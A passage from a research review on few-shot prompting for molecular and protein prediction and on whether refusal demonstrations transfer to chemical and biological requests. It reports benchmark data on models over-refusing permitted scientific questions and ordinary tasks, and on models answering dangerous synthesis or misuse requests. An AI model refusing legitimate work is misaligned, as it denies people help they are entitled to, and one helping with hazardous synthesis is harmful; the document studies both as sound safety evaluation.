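Guo and colleagues write that GPT models beat the conventional programs on four of the five datasets, but their table shows this for only three. They also conclude that similar examples generally work better than random ones. By F1, similar examples did better on three datasets, but random examples did much better on the other two. By accuracy, similar examples did clearly better only on enzyme binding, by 9 points, while random examples did better on three datasets, by 7 to 16 points.

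The near-perfect HIV scores are little evidence of chemical knowledge, because the prompts contained information closely tied to the labels, such as the result categories of the HIV activity test. When Guo and colleagues removed this information, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 62.8% with no examples and from 83.6% to 54.1% with eight similar examples. They had sampled this test set to have four in five molecules from the more common class, so always answering "no" would have scored about 80%.

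The HIV pool is also unbalanced. Only about one molecule in 28 is active, so a random draw of eight would contain no active molecule about three-quarters of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing examples by similarity does not guarantee a mix of active and inactive molecules either. A developer could retrieve the closest active and the closest inactive molecules separately, as with refusals and benign demonstrations.

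Using eight similar examples instead of four improved results on four of the five datasets, though some of the gains are small enough to be chance, since the standard error is about 5 points with 100 molecules and an accuracy near 60%. More examples also helped GPT-4 predict whether a reaction would give a high yield. Its accuracy reached 80% on one set of reactions and 76% on another, compared with 96% on both for a specialized network trained on thousands of reactions.

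Guo and colleagues repeated four tasks with SELFIES, a newer notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. GPT-4 did worse on all four than it had with SMILES. They suggest this is because models have seen far more SMILES in training.

### Learning from examples or recalling answers

Many of these datasets have been public for years, so a model may have seen the answers during training. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by hiding more and more information from nine models in the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. The models predicted numbers instead of classes for three properties: solubility in water, lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat-like liquids) and atomization energy (the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms).

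The study has six levels of disguise. At the first, the prompt names the property and shows ordinary SMILES strings with their true values. Later levels call it only a "molecular property" and then a "sample property", and replace the SMILES symbols with others using a fixed substitution. The second, fourth and sixth levels also reverse the order of the values and rescale them to run from 0 to 100. By the last level, the model has little information beyond the examples.

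The table shows how well predictions for 150 test molecules correlated with the true values when 1,000 examples were available. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, property named | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, "molecular property" | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully disguised | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
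| Average of the 10 nearest neighbors | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Formula based on character counts | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro learned to predict solubility almost entirely from the examples, since the disguise barely reduced its performance. For lipophilicity it relied much more on prior knowledge, without which it did no better than the simple methods. The last row shows a basic statistical formula that only counts how often each character appears in a SMILES string. It scored 0.89 on solubility and beat Gemini at every level on atomization energy, so learning from the examples may involve little chemistry.

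Busch and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the values. When a model got the first digit right, it also got the second right 11 to 18% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 82% for boiling points listed on Wikipedia and almost 100% for atomic weights. Guessing the second digit would succeed about 10% of the time. The models had evidently not memorized the datasets digit by digit, though they could have remembered rough values or general patterns.

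Renaming a task, such as by hiding the name of the property, does not rule out recall. The models reproduced 61% of the boiling points to three digits when given the property's name, and still reproduced 51% when the name was hidden. The share fell to 0.3% only with the full disguise.

Predictions were worse with 60 examples than with none in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, but better with 1,000 than with 60 in 21 of 27. Busch and colleagues suggest that 60 examples are enough to conflict with what a model has already learned but too few to correct it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results fit this explanation, since its correlation on atomization energy rose from 0.06 to 0.44 under full disguise, when what it had already learned could no longer interfere.

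Some of the drop at 60 examples may, however, come from the instructions. The prompt without examples asked for a number straight away, while the prompts with examples told the model to analyze the data, find similar molecules and average their values. The test molecules also differed. Testing the long prompt with its examples removed would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the examples.

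### General models shown protein sequences

There is less evidence on biological sequences, partly because "prompting" has a wider meaning in that field. *Biological Sequence with Language Model Prompting* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for DNA, RNA, proteins and drugs, and most of these methods train a specialized model or the prompt itself. PLPMpro, for example, uses learned templates with a model trained on DNA to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. For RNA, the survey describes GPTCellType, which prompts GPT-4 to name cell types from a list of active genes rather than a sequence of letters.

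Chen and colleagues put protein sequences into the prompts of general models, along with related examples. They built a pool of 79,926 questions and answers about proteins and compared three ways of retrieving examples from it. The table shows scores out of 100 for describing a protein, based on how closely the wording overlaps with a reference description.

| Examples retrieved by | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B |
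|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 23.2 |
| Similar protein sequence | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| Similar question or description | 32.6 | 30.5 |
| Both | 35.5 | 35.5 |

Similar questions helped more than similar proteins, and for Qwen3-14B similar proteins alone did not help. Because the score is higher when the answer's words match the reference description, much of the gain may come from learning how those descriptions are phrased. The best number of examples was about 11 for these fixed descriptions and 3 or 4 for open questions. Chen and colleagues chose these numbers from results on the same datasets, which probably inflates the scores a little.

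Newer work has mostly left demonstrations out. *GenomeQA* (2026) tests six general models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on DNA sequences with one fixed prompt and no examples. Mungall and Joachimiak also used none, and their results suggest that the older findings may not carry over to newer models. For 39 of 45 sampled proteins, Claude Fable 5.2 named a correct family for a section of the protein, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7. A model that can already read a protein this well needs examples less, and a misleading neighbor could reduce its accuracy more.

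### Models trained on sequences and molecules

Models trained on DNA, without any English instructions, can also learn from examples in their input. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models that predict the next letter of DNA. On promoter classification, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example to 63.6% with sixteen. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%.

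That last result differs from Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt performance on ordinary language tasks. Unlike a language model judging film reviews, Evo2 has no prior knowledge of what the labels mean, so it has to learn from the examples how the labels relate to the inputs.

Breslow and colleagues also compared Evo2 with Qwen3, a family of general language models, on 100 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule, such as reversing a string of eight symbols, and the models had to infer it from up to 128 examples. The researchers wrote the strings as DNA letters for Evo2 and as digits for Qwen3, with no arrows or line breaks between question and answer. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, to over 40% for the larger Evo2 models and about 35% for the largest Qwen3.

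The layout put Qwen3 at a disadvantage. Its largest version succeeded only 12.5% of the time when the rule was to copy the input, a task Qwen3 does easily when arrows and line breaks separate the parts. Prompts that show sequences to a general model should therefore mark clearly where each sequence ends and its label begins.

A model can also be trained mainly to learn from examples. Fifty, Leskovec and Thrun (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction*, built a model called CAMP that takes labeled molecules and predicts the label of a new one. It has about 100 million parameters and reads molecules as graphs of atoms, not as SMILES. They trained and tested it on 5,120 tasks, each of which involves predicting whether molecules affect a particular protein, and kept 157 proteins for the test. CAMP beat rival few-shot methods when there were few labeled molecules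 and roughly matched the best of them when there were more.

CAMP gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, which an ordinary prompt can't guarantee. But CAMP learned to use examples by training on thousands of similar tasks, so its success isn't evidence that a general model would do as well with the same molecules in its prompt.

### Related items on both sides of a split

A random split tends to put closely related molecules or sequences in both the demonstration pool and the test set. For example, the pool might contain caffeine while the test set contains theobromine, which differs from it by one small group of atoms. Such pairs inflate the score, as near-duplicate requests do in a safety benchmark.

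Suppose that 60% of test molecules have a close relative in the pool, and that a prompt with retrieved examples classifies 90% of those correctly but only 65% of the rest. The overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%, but users would get only 65% on new kinds of molecule.

The usual remedy is to split molecules by scaffold, the core of rings and connecting atoms left after removing a molecule's side groups. All molecules with the same scaffold go on the same side of the split. For proteins, researchers group sequences by family, or by a threshold such as 30% identity, and keep each group together.

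Retrieved examples have the greatest advantage when the data is split at random, which matters for the results on molecules. Guo and colleagues picked their test molecules at random, and they use "scaffold" to describe how they retrieved examples, not how they split the data. Similar examples showed the clearest advantage on a dataset of molecules that all target one enzyme, where close relatives are likely. Busch and colleagues also used a random split. Chen and colleagues removed near-duplicates within their pool, but the pool and the protein descriptions in the test both come from the Swiss-Prot database, so relatives could easily appear in both.

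Mungall and Joachimiak give a rough idea of how much related proteins help current models. They sorted recently published protein structures by whether the public archive already held relatives, meaning proteins with at least 30% identity. Three leading models predicted the local shape of the chain with 69 to 76% accuracy for proteins without relatives and 78 to 82% for proteins with many. The group without relatives had only 12 proteins. The prompts contained no examples, so any help from relatives came through training. The gap could be larger when the prompt includes a relative's answer.

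These splits reduce the problem but don't remove it. Two scaffolds that differ by a single atom count as different, and distantly related proteins can share a function. The right split also depends on the use. A chemist testing small variations on a known drug will always have similar molecules in the pool, so a random split among those variations is a fair test.

### Demonstrations from other tasks

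None of these studies takes demonstrations from a different property or an ordinary-language task, so none provides the scores needed to calculate a transfer ratio. CAMP comes closest because it learned from thousands of other tasks, but the molecules it receives at test time are always labeled for the property it has to predict.

Examples about another property could mislead a model. Molecules that dissolve well in fat tend to dissolve poorly in water, so a model that copied "high" from a lipophilicity example would often be wrong about solubility. Examples from ordinary language would avoid that confusion, but they could teach little beyond the form of the answer, and a weak model might not learn even that. With eight similar molecules and their yes-or-no labels in the prompt, Llama-2-13B got only 0.2% of the brain-entry questions right. Guessing would get about half right, so the model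 was evidently not answering yes or no.

A direct test would compare a model's answers about solubility under four prompts: one with no examples, one with solubility examples, one with lipophilicity examples on the same molecules, and one with yes-or-no questions in plain English as examples. The test molecules should have scaffolds that appear in none of the examples. A fifth prompt with shuffled solubility labels would show whether the model had learned from the labels or only from the format.

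## Whether refusal carries over to chemical and biological sequences

Suppose a user asks how to make a compound and identifies it only by a SMILES string. To refuse for the right reason, a model has to recognize the compound, judge that making it would be dangerous, and decline. A refusal demonstration about a neighbor's email shows only how to decline. It can't teach the model to read the string, and it provides little information about which compounds are dangerous.

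### Recognizing, judging and declining

Each step can fail on its own, and a researcher can test each one separately.

| Step | Failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | The model can't tell what the string denotes, or takes it for something else | Ask what the molecule or protein is |
| Judging | The model identifies it but sees no danger in the request | Ask whether an assistant should accept the request |
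| Declining | The model sees the danger and helps anyway | Make the request |

Suppose a model recognizes 60% of dangerous strings, sees the danger in 80% of the requests whose strings it recognizes, and refuses half of the requests in which it sees danger. It then refuses 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%, of the dangerous requests. Demonstrations that made it refuse whenever it saw danger would double this to 48%, but could not raise it further. The model could exceed 48% only by refusing strings it didn't recognize, and it would then probably refuse harmless requests too, such as those about caffeine.

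*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a large test of scientific knowledge, found that OpenAI's older model o1 applied safety rules in its reasoning but knew too little about some uncommon toxic compounds and viruses to apply them reliably. DeepSeek-R1, also an older model, seems to have had the opposite problem. It scored 88.4% at predicting whether proteins are toxic in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), yet it gave harmful responses to 84.9% of the 3,000 misuse requests in *SoSBench*. The two tests use different questions, so they don't prove that the model recognized the particular dangers it helped with, but they do show that skill at spotting toxicity did not guarantee refusal.

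A company that makes DNA to order might use a model to flag dangerous sequences. Refusing would be a mistake there, because the company needs a label for every order, especially the dangerous ones. *SciKnowEval* includes a similar task, with three demonstrations in its few-shot setting. The demonstrations raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at labeling toxic proteins from 40.9% to 61.2%, while GPT-4o's fell from 85.9% to 85.3%. Four smaller models gained between 1 and 10.5 points. The few-shot results for biology leave out the benchmark's refusal task, so they suggest only that examples can help a weak model recognize toxicity. Filling a screening prompt with refusals could make a model worse at this, as it could in a moderation tool.

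### SciSafeEval and the gap after ordinary safety training

*SciSafeEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a safety benchmark covering ordinary text, molecules, proteins and genomes. Li, Lu and colleagues ran it with no examples, with a few examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. It has about 32,000 items in 11 tasks, according to *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark.

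A few-shot setting tests transfer only if some of the demonstrations come from a different task. The abstract of *SciSafeEval* does not describe how Li and colleagues chose their demonstrations or whether they used the same ones for several tasks, and it does not report how safety changed on any task. The benchmark's few-shot setting is therefore not evidence for or against transfer from ordinary language.

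Its zero-shot results are more informative, because they show how well ordinary safety training carries over. *ERPO* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the chat version of Llama-3-8B on several benchmarks. The model gave unsafe answers to 0.8% of plain requests from AdvBench, 37.2% of those from *SciKnowEval* and 97.6% of those from *SciSafeEval*. Meta had trained it on far more examples of refusal than any prompt could hold, but the training hardly carried over. Adding a few refusals in everyday English to the prompt seems unlikely to close a gap that large.

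The size of the gap depends partly on what you think a model should refuse. Zhu and colleagues describe the tasks in *SciSafeEval* as relatively low-hazard, such as retrieving basic knowledge or classifying. If so, some of the answers counted as unsafe may be labels that a screening company would want. The judge was also a classifier built for ordinary harmful requests, so it may have trouble with molecules and proteins.

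*ERPO* trains a model to reason about a request's safety, using written rules, before it answers. It reduced Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers on *SciSafeEval* from 97.6% to 54.2%. With a standard form of preference training, the rate was 99.2%, although that training lowered the rate on *SciKnowEval* to 13.5%. *ERPO*'s training data included about 4,000 safety examples on molecules and proteins, so some of the improvement may come from their subject matter rather than the reasoning.

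A prompt could imitate the same pattern with refusal demonstrations that name the molecule, explain why the request is dangerous, and then decline. This would still depend on the model's ability to identify a new molecule, which the examples can't supply.

### Models that read molecules well but refuse differently

Current models are much better at reading molecules, so recognition may no longer be the main obstacle. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to synthesize 282 molecules. Fifty were harmless, and the rest belonged to five controlled or dangerous groups, such as explosives and scheduled drugs. Each molecule appeared in up to four notations: its common name, its registry number, and two text encodings of its structure, SMILES and InChI. The researchers describe no demonstrations in the prompts.

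They scored recognition separately. If a model failed to identify the molecule or answered about a different one, that response did not count toward its refusal rate. They also combined safety and helpfulness into an index, calculated from the SMILES prompts alone:

index = √(share of harmless requests answered × share of dangerous requests refused).

A model's index is zero if it refuses everything or answers everything. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly all the dangerous requests but also about 95% of the harmless ones, which gave it an index of about 23%. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with almost everything and scored close to zero. GPT-5.5 scored highest at about 85%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at about 84%.

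A separate part of the benchmark contains 800 questions about SMILES strings, such as how many rings a molecule has. The next table compares four models' scores on these questions with their refusal rates averaged over the four notations, all at the models' highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Structure questions correct | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous or controlled requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
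| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.5% | 7% | 85% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 92.4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.5% | 0% | 63% |

All four models read the strings well, so the wide differences in refusal must come mostly from something else, possibly how each company trained its model to judge and decline requests, or how much each model knows about what the molecules do. Refusal demonstrations could help most with a model like Claude Opus 5, which reads structures best and refuses least, while Muse Spark 1.1 needs examples of helping instead.

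Counting rings is also much easier than knowing what an unfamiliar molecule would do to a person. On 201 designer drugs, most of them close relatives of controlled substances, GPT-5.5's index fell from about 85% to 67%. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko suspect that it refuses molecules it has memorized rather than assessing their risk. If so, demonstrating a refusal for a known compound would do little to help the model refuse a new one. Part of the drop may be reasonable behavior, however, because three of the eleven drug classes contain compounds that are not scheduled, and the index still counts answering those requests as a failure. GPT-5.5 refused none of the peptides, one of these three classes.

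Rewriting the same molecules in another notation raised or lowered the average refusal rate for some groups by 7 to 15 points. A developer who tests demonstrations with common names therefore can't assume that they will work with SMILES. Increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate for controlled molecules by about 14 points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 7, so a demonstration could change a model's refusals just by making it reason for longer.

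### When a filter refuses before the model does

Companies that offer models over the internet often run a separate filter that can block a request before the model reads it or stop the answer afterward. To a user, a block looks much like a refusal by the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted filter blocks and model refusals separately for agents doing biological research. Filter blocks outnumbered model refusals in most of the configurations they tested.

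Their benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard becomes clear only when the agent analyzes the attached data. A routine task might mention a toxin because the aim is to develop an antivenom. The researchers do not describe giving the agents any demonstrations. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. These combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

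The two rates were strongly correlated across configurations (0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues take as a sign that alarming words are the main trigger for refusals. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that some companies set their filters more strictly than others.

The filter makes it hard to measure what a demonstration does. If a filter blocks a share f of requests and the model refuses a share m of those that get through, the total refusal rate is

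f + (1 − f)m.

For GPT-5.5 on routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% of requests and the model itself refused another 4%, so m, the model's refusal rate on the requests it received, was 4/60, or about 7%. If dangerous requests had the same rates and demonstrations raised m to 20%, the total share blocked or refused would rise only from 44% to 52%, although the model's own refusal rate would have nearly tripled.

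The opposite error, mistaking a change in the filter for a change in the model, is worse. Refusal demonstrations contain harmful requests, so they add alarming words to the prompt, and the filter may react to them. If this raised the share of blocked requests from 40% to 60% while the model behaved exactly as before, the total would rise from 44% to about 63%. A researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations had improved the model's refusals by nearly 19 points.

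To avoid this, researchers can record the messages providers return when they block a request, and compare the model's own refusals only on requests that got through under every prompt. Running an open model on their own computers, without a filter, is even simpler. The total rate is still the right measure for a company that wants to know how safe its product is.

Filters can also interfere with legitimate screening. Wintermute and colleagues reran the tasks, asking the agents only to judge whether each one should be accepted. In one configuration, the filter still blocked 40% of the routine tasks before GPT-5.5 could judge them. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks under these instructions, compared with 13% when asked to perform them. The researchers see this as a preliminary sign that reasoning helps. However, GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks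 rose much more, from 4% to 20%, so the instructions may mostly have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general.

### Excessive refusal in biology

*SafeSci*, from March 2026, tested 24 models on questions from seven fields, all without demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues divide the questions into safety knowledge, which a model should answer, and safety risk, which it should refuse. In their view, a model should not refuse to give information available on public websites or in public datasets. Predicting whether a protein is toxic therefore counts as safety knowledge, and a refusal counts as an error.

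The table shows refusal rates in biology for four of the models. The last column gives d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Model | Risk questions refused | Knowledge questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 45% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 7% | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 93% | −0.35 |

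Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a larger share of knowledge questions, which it should have answered, than of risk questions, which it should have refused. The same was true in physics, where it refused 42% of knowledge questions and 26% of risk questions, but in chemistry it refused only 8% of knowledge questions and 68% of risk questions. Its excessive refusal rate across all seven fields was 42%.

The 93% figure needs some caution because the same model scored 42% on biology questions with multiple-choice or true/false answers, which would be impossible if it had refused 93% of them. The two figures probably cover different mixtures of questions. But newer models can also refuse scientific questions. *onepot-Bench 0* reports that Claude Fable 5, at high reasoning effort, refused 75 of the 800 questions about molecular structure, mostly those about large biological molecules.

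More refusal demonstrations could only make a model like this worse. It would be more useful to add benign demonstrations in which the assistant answers a question about toxicity, then test whether the model still refuses the risk questions.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to teach the distinction by training on a dataset of 1.5 million examples of questions to answer and questions to refuse. For Qwen3-8B in chemistry, refusals of risk questions rose from 37% to 83%, and accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 52% to 77%. In biology, refusals rose from 41% to 95%, but accuracy fell from 56% to 42%. The researchers attribute the fall to over-refusal, because the model had not learned which questions to refuse. A few demonstrations probably won't teach this distinction in biology if such a large training set didn't.

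### Training on molecules with harmful and permitted requests

A much smaller dataset worked better when it separated the danger of a molecule from the purpose of the request. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 618 hazardous molecules and wrote both harmful and permitted requests about them. They added ordinary chemistry tasks on safe molecules, for a total of 3,702 examples. The method changes the model's weights instead of using demonstrations.

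*SafeMol* starts from a chemistry model that takes text and, optionally, a graph of the molecule's atoms and bonds. During training, one small added component predicts whether the molecule is hazardous, and another predicts whether the user wants practical instructions, so the model is trained directly on these judgments as well as on the wording of its replies. Training also brings the model's internal representations of text and graphs closer together, so that safety learned with one kind of input is more likely to apply to the other.

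The table gives results for the main model, Omni-Mol v2.

| Measure | Text only, before | Text only, after | With graph, before | With graph, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests attempted | 50% | 0% | 92% | 2% |
| Permitted requests about hazardous molecules refused | 2% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Ordinary chemistry tasks refused | 0% | 16% | 0% | 11% |

After training, the model refused almost every harmful request and still answered almost every permitted question about the same kinds of molecule. This is stronger evidence of judgment than a high refusal rate alone, because a model that reacted only to dangerous molecules would have refused the permitted questions too.

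The last row is less encouraging. The ordinary tasks, like the harmful requests, call for experimental procedures, so the model may sometimes refuse because of the form of the request, regardless of the molecule. The drawback was greater for ReactXT, a more specialized model. Its attempts at harmful requests fell from 83% to 9% with text alone, but its refusals of ordinary tasks rose from about 1% to 38%.

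*SafeMol* shows that changing a model's weights, using about 3,000 training examples, can produce nearly complete refusal on molecules. It doesn't show that prompts can do the same, but its design suggests how to write demonstrations. A prompt could include two examples about the same hazardous molecule, with the assistant refusing a request for instructions in one and answering a question about safe disposal in the other. A third example could give the procedure for a harmless molecule, to discourage the model from refusing all procedures.

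### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would cross three kinds of demonstration with the same three kinds of request: ordinary text, molecules and proteins. That gives nine combinations. In three of them the demonstrations match the request, and in the other six they would have to transfer. The experiment could run as follows:

1. For each kind of request, collect 200 hazardous requests, 200 harmless ones with the same wording, and 100 screening questions for which the right response is a label. Keep molecules with the same scaffold, and proteins of the same family, out of both the demonstrations and the test.
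2. In a separate session, ask the model to identify each molecule and protein, and record which ones it recognizes.
3. Write one system instruction and use it throughout, apart from one control with no instruction and no demonstrations.
4. For each kind of demonstration, draw ten random sets of two refusals and two helpful answers.
5. Add the instruction alone, and the instruction with four helpful answers of each kind.
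6. Record provider blocks, the model's own refusals and partial disclosures separately.

This requires running 1,500 requests with each of 35 prompts (30 with mixed demonstrations and five controls), for a total of 52,500 responses per model. An open model without a filter is the best one to test first. Only people authorized to handle the hazardous items should have access to them, as in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which has released only one pair of example tasks.

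The invented results below are for molecule requests. They show two ways in which text demonstrations could appear to work.

| Prompt | Hazardous refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Text demonstrations, outcome A | 65% | 17% | 1.34 |
| Text demonstrations, outcome B | 65% | 6% | 1.94 |
| Molecule demonstrations | 80% | 6% | 2.40 |

Text demonstrations raise refusals of hazardous requests by 25 points in both outcomes. In outcome A, the model has only become more reluctant to help with molecules in general. Outcome B is transfer, because the model refuses hardly any more of the harmless requests. The transfer ratio for d′, with the instruction alone as the baseline, is about −0.05 in outcome A and 0.54 in outcome B.

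To be convincing, outcome B should appear in most of the ten draws, and the model should keep answering the screening questions. The gain should also come mainly from molecules the model recognized in the separate session. If refusals rise just as much for strings it could not identify, the model is probably reacting to the presence of a chemical string. Even 200 requests of each kind are barely enough, since the gain of 0.55 in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.24.

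If molecule demonstrations worked better on the protein requests than text demonstrations did, the model would have learned something about scientific strings in general. If only matching demonstrations worked, developers would need separate examples for each kind of input. Repeating the molecule requests with common names instead of SMILES would show whether a failure came from the notation or from the change of subject to chemistry.
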